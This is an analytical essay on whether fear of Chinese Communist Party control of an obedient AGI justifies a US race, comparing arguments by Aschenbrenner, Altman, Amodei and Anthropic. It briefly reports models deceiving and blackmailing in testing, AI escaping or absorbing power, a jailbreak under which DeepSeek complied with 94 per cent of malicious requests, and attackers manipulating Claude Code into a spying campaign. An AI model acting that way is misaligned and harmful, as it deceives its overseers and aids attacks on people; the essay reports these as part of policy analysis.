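# Fear of Chinese Communist Party control of AGI as a reason to race

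## The argument and its premises

Many people who want the United States to reach advanced artificial intelligence (AI) before China give a political reason. The Chinese Communist Party permits no opposition, censors what its citizens read and already uses AI to watch them, and its critics expect it to use far more capable AI in the same ways. They would fear this even if the technology worked exactly as intended. Many also fear that Chinese developers would be careless and lose control of what they built. Both fears support staying ahead of China, so people who advise it don't always say which one is their reason.

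An imagined case separates the two. Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou builds the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Nothing goes wrong technically. The system does not deceive its engineers, copy itself onto other computers or help anyone make a pathogen, and it carries out the Party leadership's orders as the leadership intended. Hospitals and factories run better. What, if anything, has the world lost?

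If the Chinese Communist Party built an AGI that caused no accident, someone worried only about accidents should think the world had lost very little. Anyone who thinks it had lost a great deal must be objecting to the party's control of the AGI.

### Two rationales, and the length of a lead

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) describes AGI as a system that is highly capable, general across subjects and able to act without constant oversight, all at or above the level of the best people. Superintelligence is AI far beyond that level. An AI is aligned to its controller if it reliably does what that person or body wants, whether or not what they want is good. "Alignment" often means that an AI acts well toward people in general, but the Hangzhou case depends only on the narrower sense.

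Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, makes a similar distinction in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks readers to imagine fifty million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing together in one country around 2027. He separates the danger that this population has hostile aims of its own from the danger that it obeys a dictator who then dominates everyone else.

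Under the control rationale, the United States should lead because even a safe AGI would be a grave harm in the Party's hands. Under the carelessness rationale, it should lead because Chinese developers or leaders would run higher risks of catastrophe, meaning loss of human control over AI or a disaster of similar size.

The control rationale and the carelessness rationale can each be true without the other. In January 2026 Xi Jinping told officials that AI must not "spiral out of control", according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). If he meant it, his government might test an AGI for a year longer than any American company would, then use the obedient system to identify and silence every critic in the country. In that case the carelessness rationale would fail and the control rationale would hold. Alternatively, Chinese leaders might sincerely want to share the benefits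 of AI and leave their neighbours alone, but a laboratory that is short of chips and behind schedule might skip the tests and lose control of the system. The leaders' good intentions would then make no difference, since the system wouldn't be obeying them.

People do mix the worry that China would be careless with AGI with the worry about Chinese values. In an online discussion of AI risk, *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, one participant recalled several cases of the same person citing runaway AI as the central worry on one occasion and Chinese values on another, depending on who they were with. The difference matters because evidence that Beijing is careful should influence someone worried about carelessness much more than someone worried about Chinese values.

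Racing is also different from having a lead. Racing means speeding up AI development, or refusing to slow it, in order to stay ahead of a rival. Another participant in the same discussion doubted that anyone chooses between AGI in America and AGI in China, and thought the more realistic choice was whether China gets there six to twelve months after the United States or three to six months after. A country with a nine-month lead could spend three months on safety tests and still finish six months ahead. The United States could also lengthen its lead by denying China chips, without American laboratories speeding up. And if Chinese firms copy American advances quickly enough, American laboratories could race and still gain no lead. So a person can regard Party-controlled AGI as a calamity and still oppose racing.

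### The six premises

Written out in full, the control argument for racing has six premises.

1. Developers can make AGI obey its controller.
2. If Chinese laboratories lead, the Party will control the result.
3. The Party would use that control for repression at home, coercion abroad or permanent rule.
4. US-led AI would be substantially better.
5. Racing changes who leads.
6. The gain from changing who leads exceeds the risk that racing adds.

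Premises 1 to 3 describe a bad outcome, but they don't by themselves give a reason to prefer an American lead. An American government or company with an obedient AGI might abuse it too, so premise 4 has to establish that this abuse would be much less bad. Premise 5, which is easy to overlook, connects the preference to something Americans can do. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) expected China to remain at least a close second in AI, which leaves open how much extra haste would widen the American lead. Premise 6 is about whether the benefit of haste outweighs the harm, since haste may raise the chance of a catastrophe that would fall on Americans and Chinese alike.

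Premise 3 combines three harms that differ greatly in scale. Repression inside China would fall mainly on people who already live under the Party, while coercion abroad would reach China's neighbours and trading partners. Permanent rule, if AI made it possible, would extend to people not yet born. Someone who expects repression but doubts that the Party's rule would be permanent has a weaker reason to accept the dangers of a race.

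Premises 1 and 6 are also linked, because both depend on how hard it is to make an AGI obedient. If it is easy, the concern about Party control applies fully and racing adds little danger. If it is hard, a Party-controlled AGI is less likely, and racing is more dangerous because laboratories need the time to work on alignment. The argument is therefore strongest for people who expect alignment to be fairly easy.

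### Whether anyone would be in control

Some people reject premise 1 outright. Aguirre, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, makes their case in a later essay, *Control Inversion*. In the passage that the newsletter Import AI quotes, he argues that a tool gives its user power, while an AI will "absorb power" as it becomes more intelligent and autonomous. Whoever wins the race ends up in conflict with something faster and more capable than themselves. On this view the Hangzhou case is impossible, at least for superintelligence. Such a system would have no need to follow orders from the general secretary in Beijing or the president in Washington, so it would hardly matter which of them had built it.

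Amodei, whose company builds such systems, takes a middle position. He concedes that AI models are unpredictable and hard to control, lists deception and blackmail among the behaviours that researchers have seen, and says training a model is more like growing something than building it. But he thinks the claim that powerful AI will inevitably seize power rests on tidy reasoning about training, which in his experience often turns out wrong. He therefore treats loss of control as a real risk of unknown size. This view still supports the control rationale, but less strongly, because the more someone doubts that the Party could control its AI, the less weight they should give the harms of Party control.

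Aguirre's objection applies most strongly to systems much more capable than people. A less capable AGI might stay obedient for years, and in that time a police ministry could do a great deal with the equivalent of millions of tireless analysts. So someone can believe that nobody will control superintelligence and still fear an obedient AGI in the Party's hands. But that person cannot easily treat racing as the remedy, because a race that doesn't stop at AGI brings the uncontrollable system closer.

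### How the Party controls a private laboratory

Ownership records can make premise 2 look doubtful. Private firms have driven most of the growth in Chinese AI, as RAND noted. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced the owners of five leading Chinese developers through company filings and found that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, holds 81.6 per cent of its Chinese operating company. Under the reported terms of a funding round in June 2026, the only outside investor with a vote was a national AI fund with 0.28 per cent. At Moonshot, another of the five, the report traced 18.1 per cent through layers of funds to eighteen government bodies, but the founder holds 51.8 per cent. These stakes would not let officials outvote either founder.

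The Party also works through cells in almost every large technology company. These units of Party members teach ideology, check compliance and watch for disloyalty. Von Carnap (2025), in *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics*, gives an official count of 1.6 million cells in private companies by 2023 and says that some of them steer executives' decisions. The state also holds "golden shares" in a few firms, tiny stakes that can carry a board seat or a veto. They are aimed mainly at the data and content of large internet companies. Officials summon executives far more often than they buy shares. Von Carnap counts 8,608 formal interviews in 2022 and 11,159 in 2024.

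Chinese tech firms that defied the state have faced heavy fines. After the ride-hailing company Didi went ahead with a New York listing in 2021, regulators accused it of feigning compliance and fined it 8 billion yuan, about 1.2 billion dollars. *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* (Nye and Sun, 2026) describes that case and Alibaba's. Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant had to suspend its listing, and regulators then fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan. Nye and Sun argue that firms learned from these cases and now fit their plans to state aims before anyone orders them to. American export controls have increased the state's leverage, since officials control much of the access to scarce computing power. Shanghai alone offered 6 billion yuan in vouchers that can cover a favoured firm's whole bill for rented computing.

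Some of Nye and Sun's evidence fits a simpler explanation. They treat the decision by Zhipu, a Beijing developer, to train on Huawei's chips as a sign of political alignment, but the United States had just put Zhipu on a trade restriction list, which gave it commercial reasons to buy Chinese chips. The evidence that the Party coerces companies is stronger than the evidence that companies act on what they expect it to want.

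Control over people may matter most for AGI, because only a small number of people have the knowledge. Chinese authorities now require leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get permission before they travel abroad, according to Bloomberg's sources cited in The Insider's *Китай ужесточает ограничения на выезд для AI-специалистов*. The rules also cover founders and senior managers.

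The case of Manus showed the same priorities. Manus is a start-up that makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. It moved its office from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025, and Meta announced in December that it would buy the company (Fortune, 2026). By March, officials had called the chief executive and the chief scientist back to Beijing and barred them from leaving. In April, China's planning agency prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement, according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

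Beijing is also tightening its control over the models themselves. Companies must already pass a government review before they offer generative AI to the public, and in July 2026 officials were discussing whether to make laboratories postpone some releases, according to Huang and Li in *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love*. A draft rule of October 2026 would help keep certain very large or highly ranked systems under Chinese control by restricting the export of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. In the Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a ministry spokesperson says the rules should help keep AI "under human control".

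The Party's control is incomplete. Nye and Sun themselves observe that private firms have often passively resisted orders from above. Official attention has also varied. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that in the years after China's 2017 national AI plan, the agencies that police online content played only a marginal part in AI policy, and much of the money came from private and foreign investors. Beijing's reach abroad is uncertain, and Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing* (2026) doubted whether the government could stop the sale of a company no longer based in China.

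Open release is a larger gap. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, and nobody can recall a copy once it has been downloaded. A laboratory that published an AGI would give it to the Party's rivals as well as to the Party. The draft rule exempts technology already in the public domain, and a state-media account reported in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Firms can therefore still release models openly for now, though they increasingly need official consent.

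Premise 2 requires only that the Party could take over a system it judged decisive, not that it direct research from day to day. For a laboratory inside China that kept its weights secret, the evidence supports that. The main uncertainty is timing, because a laboratory might have the system before the leadership understood what it was. RAND found that officials in Beijing talk about AI mostly in terms of industry and economic growth, and talk less than Washington does about a race to AGI. Until the leadership understood, an obedient AGI would take orders from the founder and his engineers. They could try to use it to bargain or try to hide it, but they would need permission to leave the country, and the authorities could seize their computers.

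## What advocates of racing say, and which premise each relies on

Most published arguments for an American lead combine the control rationale with the carelessness rationale. One way to find out which one an argument needs is to remove every claim that Chinese developers or leaders take greater risks than American ones, assume that Beijing is exactly as careful as Washington, and check whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the argument relies on the control rationale; otherwise, it relies on the carelessness rationale.

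"Exactly as careful" means that a catastrophe would be equally likely whichever government led, even if both were reckless. The test applies to arguments, not to the people who make them, because an author may worry about Chinese accidents but write only about Chinese repression.

### Aschenbrenner's parentheses

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on every other power. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a hundred hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects billions of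 automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could matter as much as the coalition's lead of decades.

Aschenbrenner also thinks the Party could use AI to lock in its power. A ruler whose soldiers and police were obedient robots would no longer have to fear a coup or an uprising, and AI systems loyal to him could check every citizen for dissent. Aschenbrenner writes that he doesn't know what the right values are, and that he believes in democracy for that reason, because it lets people experiment and correct their mistakes. This is a fairly robust version of premise 4, that US-led AI would be substantially better, because it doesn't assume that American values are superior. Even someone quite cynical about American leaders could accept it, provided that voters and courts can still remove or overrule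 them.

He also admits that he does not know what the Party intends, and that it might leave other countries alone even if it had superintelligence. But he argues that the record of such regimes makes this too risky to rely on.

Aschenbrenner raises Chinese carelessness in parentheses, and the rest of his argument would stand without these asides. In one, he imagines China stealing a finished American system and then reaching superintelligence first by applying less caution, skipping both sensible checks and "unreasonable regulation and delay." Elsewhere in his series, he warns that liberty will not survive if Xi Jinping gets AGI first, and adds in parentheses that American leadership is the only realistic path to a safe AGI.

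The claim that Chinese leaders would be careless about AI safety is in tension with the fear that they would establish a permanent dictatorship. A government that rushed through the most dangerous stage of development would be more likely to lose control of its AI, and then it would have no obedient robot police to keep it in power. The claim and the fear could both be right, but each makes the other less likely unless alignment is easy.

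Aschenbrenner's longer argument about safety relies on the control rationale, though a reader could mistake it for the carelessness rationale. He argues that with a two-year lead, American developers could pause for six months during the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI rapidly builds better AI, to make sure they still had control of the AI. If they were only two months ahead, fear of the Party would almost certainly keep them from pausing. This argument does not depend on how Chinese engineers behave. The Americans would take the extra risk because they fear what Beijing would do with superintelligence. If they feared only accidents, and knew that Beijing was as careful as they were, they could let Beijing finish first.

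### Altman and Amodei

A month after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented a choice between two futures in the *Washington Post*. In one, the United States and its allies build AI and spread its benefits widely. In the other, authoritarian states or movements use it to entrench and extend their power. His argument relies on a premise about who controls the technology and what they want it for, so it would still apply even if China were as careful as the United States in developing AI.

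Dario Amodei has written more on the subject than any other head of an AI company discussed here. His *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is mainly about the good that AI could do, but it also proposes what he called an "entente strategy". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he wanted a group of allied countries to scale up AI quickly while denying their rivals the key chips. The allies, backed by a superior AI-equipped military, would then offer authoritarian countries a share in AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Because the offer depends on political reform, a government with well-run laboratories but no elections would not qualify.

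In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei's case for keeping China behind relies on the premise that the Chinese Communist Party could use AI to seize power, not that it would develop AI carelessly. The first of his five categories of risk is AI systems that pursue aims of their own, and that chapter doesn't mention China. Its complaint about negligent companies is aimed at the industry in general, and he proposes legislation as the remedy. The Party appears in the third category, misuse of AI for seizing power, at the top of a list of actors he fears. He chose them for their access to AI, their existing political power and their history of repression, and doesn't consider how carefully they test their models. After describing the tools he fears, from drone armies to personalised propaganda, he writes "This is why" to explain his years of insistence on keeping China behind.

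Amodei puts democracies with strong AI second on his list, ahead of other non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies fourth. He therefore doesn't treat premise 4 as obvious. He wants legal limits on what democratic governments may do with AI, including a ban on domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. His case for an American lead depends on those limits holding.

Amodei also argues that the Party could use powerful AI for repression without winning a race. If several blocs had powerful AI and none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI with which to resist. His concern about repression therefore doesn't depend on his argument about world conquest. But repression is harder to use as a reason to race, because an American lead would not by itself free anyone in China.

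The geopolitics chapter of *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Amodei published later in 2026, relies on the same premises. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines, and says AI may make permanent repression possible. He does not claim in the chapter that Beijing is careless. He asks democracies to coordinate on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but presents this as joint work within a coalition. Countries could join if they met its standards, one of which is rejecting AI-powered repression.

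Amodei has said more about carelessness in conversation. Shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, he gave ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, two reasons for wanting to stay ahead of China. He did not think authoritarian governments would use powerful AI well, and he thought an even race would leave neither side any reason to stop for safety. He suggested that a two-year lead would let Americans spend six months making their own systems safe. If the two countries were level, he added, Americans would have to fear both that China's systems weren't safe and that China would use them to dominate the United States.

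He had some evidence. Anthropic had tested whether DeepSeek's models would give out information about biological weapons that people couldn't easily find on Google or in textbooks. He said they did worse than basically any other model Anthropic had tested, with no blocks at all. He didn't think that generation of models was dangerous in this way, but he thought later ones might be. He advised DeepSeek's engineers to take the risks seriously, or better still to come and work in the United States.

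Later in the same interview, Amodei said his view on all of this would be "completely different" if China had taken a more liberal path over the previous ten or fifteen years. His reason for wanting a lead therefore depends on how the Party governs, since the hypothetical changes that and leaves Chinese engineers as they were. This is one remark in one interview, but his essays support the same reading.

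### Anthropic's case to Congress and the public

Anthropic, as a company, has made the argument publicly twice. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025, and his written statement is titled *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). On 14 May 2026 the company published a longer paper, *2028* (2026), which describes two possible versions of that year. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China is putting them to use faster.

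Anthropic gives three reasons for preferring the wider gap, and only one of them has anything to do with carelessness.

According to the repression argument, dictators have always been limited by their need for people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and powerful AI may remove that limit. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where the Party already uses facial recognition, biometric records and intercepted communications against the Uyghurs. It expects stronger AI to make such systems cheaper and more thorough, and it expects China to export them.

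The military argument relies on the premise that new AI can be put to use quickly. Anthropic says that whoever controls a new model can field its abilities within weeks, and that the Chinese army is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The company's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, which can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks without help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the argument goes, the Party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure.

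The race-pressure argument is that a close contest makes everybody less careful. Companies on both sides would rush their releases, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This is Aschenbrenner's point about margins in more moderate language, and it too would hold if the two countries were equally careful to begin with. Anthropic then adds figures about Chinese laboratories, the only part of its case that relies on China being less careful. Without them, the repression and military arguments would be unchanged, and the race-pressure argument would still hold.

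The paper also bears on premise 5, that American action can change who leads. Nearly all of Anthropic's proposals aim to hold China back. It wants to stop chip smuggling, close Chinese companies' access to American chips in data centres abroad, and punish "distillation", in which a laboratory trains its own model on the answers of a rival's better one. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it sees no finish line after which one side has won for good. Much of what it proposes would lengthen a lead without any American laboratory speeding up, though it also wants democratic economies to adopt AI faster.

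One of Aschenbrenner's main claims, according to Axios in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), was that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to the Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026. In May 2026, Anthropic attributed China's small distance behind the frontier to smuggled chips, rented computing power and distillation. It did not list theft of those breakthroughs as a cause, though such a theft might have gone unnoticed.

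Chhabra's testimony is similar but puts more emphasis on ideology. He tells the senators that the contest over democratic values is "perhaps most important", ahead of economic advantage and national security in the narrow sense. He quotes John Garnaut, a former Australian government adviser, who thinks Xi wants total ideological control both inside and outside China.

He also describes a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributes, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into attacking about thirty organisations, and the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work on its own. The case is good evidence for premise 3, at least for coercion and espionage abroad, but it is poor evidence that an American lead protects anyone, because the attackers used an American model.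 Chhabra proposes restricting access, and he notes that in the same month Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operate.

Chhabra's testimony discusses Chinese carelessness with AI in one paragraph, under the last of his four recommendations. He asks the United States and its allies to agree on voluntary standards for trustworthy AI, and observes that leading Chinese laboratories don't generally publish their tests for misalignment or their measures against misuse. If China were as careful as the United States, there would be less reason for this recommendation, though it also covers censorship and data security. The case for his other recommendations, on chips, chip-making machines and remote access, would be just as strong.

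### What the figures on Chinese laboratories measure

Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed testing whether its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's refusals. The model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic says the pattern has continued, citing an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse weapons-related requests far more often than American models did.

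The gap of 94 to 8 is hard to explain away, but it and the count of thirteen laboratories are narrower facts than "China is careless about AI catastrophe". The count measures publication, and a laboratory can test a model without publishing the results. Chhabra left that possibility open when he wrote of Chinese evaluations "to the extent they are being conducted at all". Silence doesn't prove that a company does no testing, but it would also be a mistake to assume that silent companies test thoroughly.

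The refusal rates measure whether a model will help a criminal or a terrorist. They are relevant to the carelessness rationale, because a plague designed with AI's help could be a catastrophe on the scale that matters here. But people who say a rival might be careless most often fear loss of control, and the rates don't measure whether a model would deceive its developers or escape from them.

Open release also makes refusal rates harder to interpret. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, and anyone who has the weights can strip out the safeguards, as Anthropic points out. A published model with excellent refusals would therefore be only a little safer than one with poor refusals. Publishing the weights is more dangerous than refusing poorly, but Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models to themselves. The Party would be very unlikely to let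 a company publish an AGI it regarded as decisive. Today's refusal rates are thus weak evidence of how the state would handle such a system, even if they are informative about the companies.

### What officials say

Officials under President Biden took up the AGI version of the argument. Transformer describes three ideas that spread among them after ChatGPT appeared: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. On those assumptions, the argument hardly depends on China being careless, because a careful rival would gain the same dominance.

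The Trump administration kept the word "race" but changed its meaning. Its 2025 AI Action Plan opens by saying that the United States is racing for global dominance in AI. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American rather than Chinese technology. His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea that AGI is imminent as a harmful distraction. If AGI isn't near, fear of the Party controlling an obedient AGI is no reason to hurry, and the remaining race is largely a contest for customers. That contest would continue even if Beijing were careful with AI, and probably even if it were democratic.

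Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Taken literally, this includes Japan and France as well as China, so it is not a claim about the Party's values or Chinese negligence. Senator Ted Cruz has stated the control rationale explicitly, warning that a Chinese victory would turn AI into a tool of surveillance and control for a communist state.

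### The texts compared

| Text | Date | Control claims | Military claims | Carelessness claims | If Beijing were as careful as Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | Robot police and total surveillance could make Party rule permanent | A lead of one to three years could be decisive | Two remarks in parentheses | Conclusion survives |
| Altman, *Washington Post* article | July 2024 | Authoritarians would use AI to entrench their power | They would also expand that power | None in the choice he poses | Conclusion survives |
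| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | 2024 | Autocracies could become very hard to reform or overthrow | Allies need superior AI-equipped forces | None in the entente plan | Conclusion survives |
| Amodei's interview with ChinaTalk | Early 2025 | Authoritarian governments would use AI badly | China might dominate a weaker United States | Chinese systems may not be safe; DeepSeek did very badly on a bioweapons test | Conclusion survives with less support |
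| Trump administration statements | 2025–2026 | Little about AGI | Dominance, mostly through exports | Bessent's remark on safety standards | Conclusion survives, since the aim is market dominance |
| Chhabra, Senate testimony | December 2025 | Democratic values are "perhaps most important" | Spying, cyberattacks and military use | One paragraph on unpublished evaluations | Conclusion survives; one of four recommendations weakens |
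| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | January 2026 | The Party has the clearest path to AI-enabled totalitarianism | Powerful AI might defeat every other country | None about China | Conclusion survives |
| Anthropic, *2028* | May 2026 | Automated repression at home and for export | New abilities reach the field in weeks | Published evaluations, refusal rates, open release | Conclusion survives; the race-pressure argument loses its figures |
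| Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | 2026 | Repression may become permanent | Three years' lead is like Marines against swordsmen | None about China | Conclusion survives |

None of these advocates makes Chinese carelessness the main reason for wanting a lead. It matters most in the ChinaTalk interview and in Anthropic's paper, where it supports a conclusion already reached for other reasons. People who do put it first are easier to find in informal debate. Their case would rest mainly on the three-in-thirteen count and the refusal rates, so evidence that Chinese laboratories are being careful ought to change their minds. A company could publish a full set of evaluations next month, but Amodei's reason for wanting a lead would remain until China's political system changed.

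Every argument based on fear of an obedient AGI also relies on premise 1, that developers can make AGI obey. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both warn at length that this may be difficult. They respond by arguing for a lead large enough that developers can use part of it for safety. Amodei calls the trade-off genuine, and in September 2026 he published another essay calling for the industry to coordinate on its pace.

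### Whose interests the race story serves

Claims of an AI race with China predate these texts, and companies have made money from them. In 2017 China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors. He was testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

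Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell AI services to the Pentagon, made the same appeal for a different purpose, urging the department to spend more to counter China. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In that period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won one worth $249 million. On the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling the new president that America must win the AI war.

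Opponents of regulation have also used the race with China as an argument. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to tell voters that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its submission on the AI Action Plan, and used the rivalry to argue for looser copyright rules for training data and faster construction of data centres. Shortly after his essays came out, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mainly in energy, chips and data centres, which he had urged the country to build.

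Companies with opposite interests all claim to be beating China. Anthropic wants Washington to keep advanced chips from Chinese laboratories. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls such controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

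Transformer also discloses an interest. Its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded some of the think tanks behind the Biden administration's chip controls, gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

The reply to all this is that a motive doesn't refute an argument. Wang's contracts have no bearing on what the Party would do with an obedient AGI. Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere, but points out that Beijing's AI+ Initiative, the main plan for spreading AI through the economy, never mentions AGI, and that officials have made no move to combine the country's computing power in one effort. This is a better objection because it suggests that the United States could hold its lead without much haste, which weakens premise 5. It does less to weaken premise 3, because a government that isn't trying to build AGI could still misuse one that its companies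 had built.

Motives matter where outsiders can't check the facts. Anyone can inspect Amodei's reasoning about surveillance, but few people can verify Anthropic's attribution of a cyberattack to the Chinese state, or its account of how much Chinese rivals gain from distillation. Anthropic competes with those rivals, so readers have good reason to look for independent confirmation. The company gave up revenue when it barred Chinese-owned customers, which is some evidence of sincerity. But chip controls also hold back its competitors, and the restrictions it asks for would cost Nvidia much more than Anthropic.

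The lobbying against regulation is weakest on a different premise, that Chinese companies face lighter rules. When Sacks praised Trump for revoking Biden's executive order on AI, he complained that Biden had burdened American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Zuckerberg made a similar argument in 2018. Unlike most arguments for racing, this one depends on how Beijing behaves, because American companies would lose no ground if Chinese companies faced equally heavy rules. But Chinese companies already face government review before release, and neither man's claim concerns catastrophe.

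## Repression inside China with obedient AI

Repression inside China is the least speculative harm in premise 3, because the Party already uses AI to repress its critics. But it is a reason to fear AGI in particular only if AGI would make the repression much worse. Advocates of the control rationale usually expect that it would, because with an obedient AI the Party would no longer have to rely on people.

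### The people a dictator relies on

To monitor a country, a ruler needs people to listen to conversations, work out which ones matter, guess who will cause trouble next and detain them. These people have to be paid, they make mistakes, some act out of spite, and occasionally they refuse orders. Amodei gives refusal the most weight, because people often have limits to how cruel they will be and an AI that simply obeyed would have none. But refusal has not reliably protected people in China. In 1989, enough soldiers followed orders for the government to crush the pro-democracy protests.

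Depending on many people to carry out repression also limits a ruler. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, points out that mass informing of the kind the Stasi ran in East Germany damages trust between citizens and slows economic growth, and that a large security bureaucracy may threaten the ruler who created it. Digital surveillance needs fewer people, so it reduces both problems.

Xu, a political scientist, focuses mainly on another difficulty, that citizens who fear punishment hide what they think. A ruler who can't tell radicals from moderates with ordinary complaints has to spend money on everyone. Pensions, clinics and farm spending keep the moderates content, and without the moderates the radicals can't stage a large protest. Once the ruler can identify the radicals, it is cheaper to arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu's theory therefore predicts more arrests and less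 public spending as surveillance improves, so even citizens with no interest in politics would be worse off.

AI can take over the enforcers' work in four stages: collecting information, analysing it, ranking people by how likely they are to cause trouble, and stopping them by force. Phones, cameras and identity-card scanners gather far more than informers could. Analysis is harder to automate, because until recently a person had to read the messages or watch the footage.

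China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance network that went into operation in 2003, shows how much simple software can do. According to an official whom Xu interviewed in Sichuan in 2015, the system alerts the local police when a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes a grievance to higher authorities) books a ticket to the provincial capital or Beijing. This automates the surveillance and prediction, but the police still have to send officers to stop the journey.

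A ruler who automates everything except the use of force still depends on police who might refuse orders. He needs fewer of them and can send them to the right address, but only obedient machines with physical power would end that dependence. The most frightening version of the argument therefore requires advanced robots or drones as well as AGI, although an AGI might help design them.

### Amodei's four tools

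Amodei lists four ways a government could use powerful AI to seize or keep power. The first is fully autonomous weapons. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. He acknowledges that the drones in the Ukraine war are not yet fully autonomous. Anthropic's example of DeepSeek models coordinating unmanned vehicles comes from army procurement. Neither Amodei nor Anthropic gives a case of China using autonomous weapons against its own people.

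China's cameras and police databases already do part of the surveillance that Amodei fears AI could make possible. The full version could break into any computer, read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. He concedes that this would exceed anything that exists today, even under the Party.

The third tool is propaganda, in the form of an AI companion that knows someone for years and gradually shapes their opinions. Amodei cites as evidence the strong psychological hold that chatbots already have on some users, such as those who form romantic attachments to them or develop delusions. This does not show that a government could direct such influence at a whole population. Chinese internet users have often been unreceptive to official persuasion, and Noema's *China's 'responsive' authoritarianism*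 found that it can provoke creative mockery. But people might be less guarded with a companion they had chosen themselves than with a police department's social media account.

The last tool is strategic advice from what Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman. It would plan how to use the other three. Inside China, it might advise the leadership on which activist to arrest, or when a small concession would end a strike. Amodei gives no present-day example, and outsiders would struggle to detect such advice.

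China's most developed AI tools for repression collect and sort information, while AI that would replace the police is mostly still a forecast.

### The policing app in Xinjiang

The Party is least restrained in Xinjiang, in the north-west, where 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. The authorities there began mass detentions in late 2016 and, by credible estimates, held up to a million people in "political education" camps. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (May 2019), Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that police and other officials used to communicate with the region's main surveillance system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered the app, and the researchers recreated many of its screens from the code.

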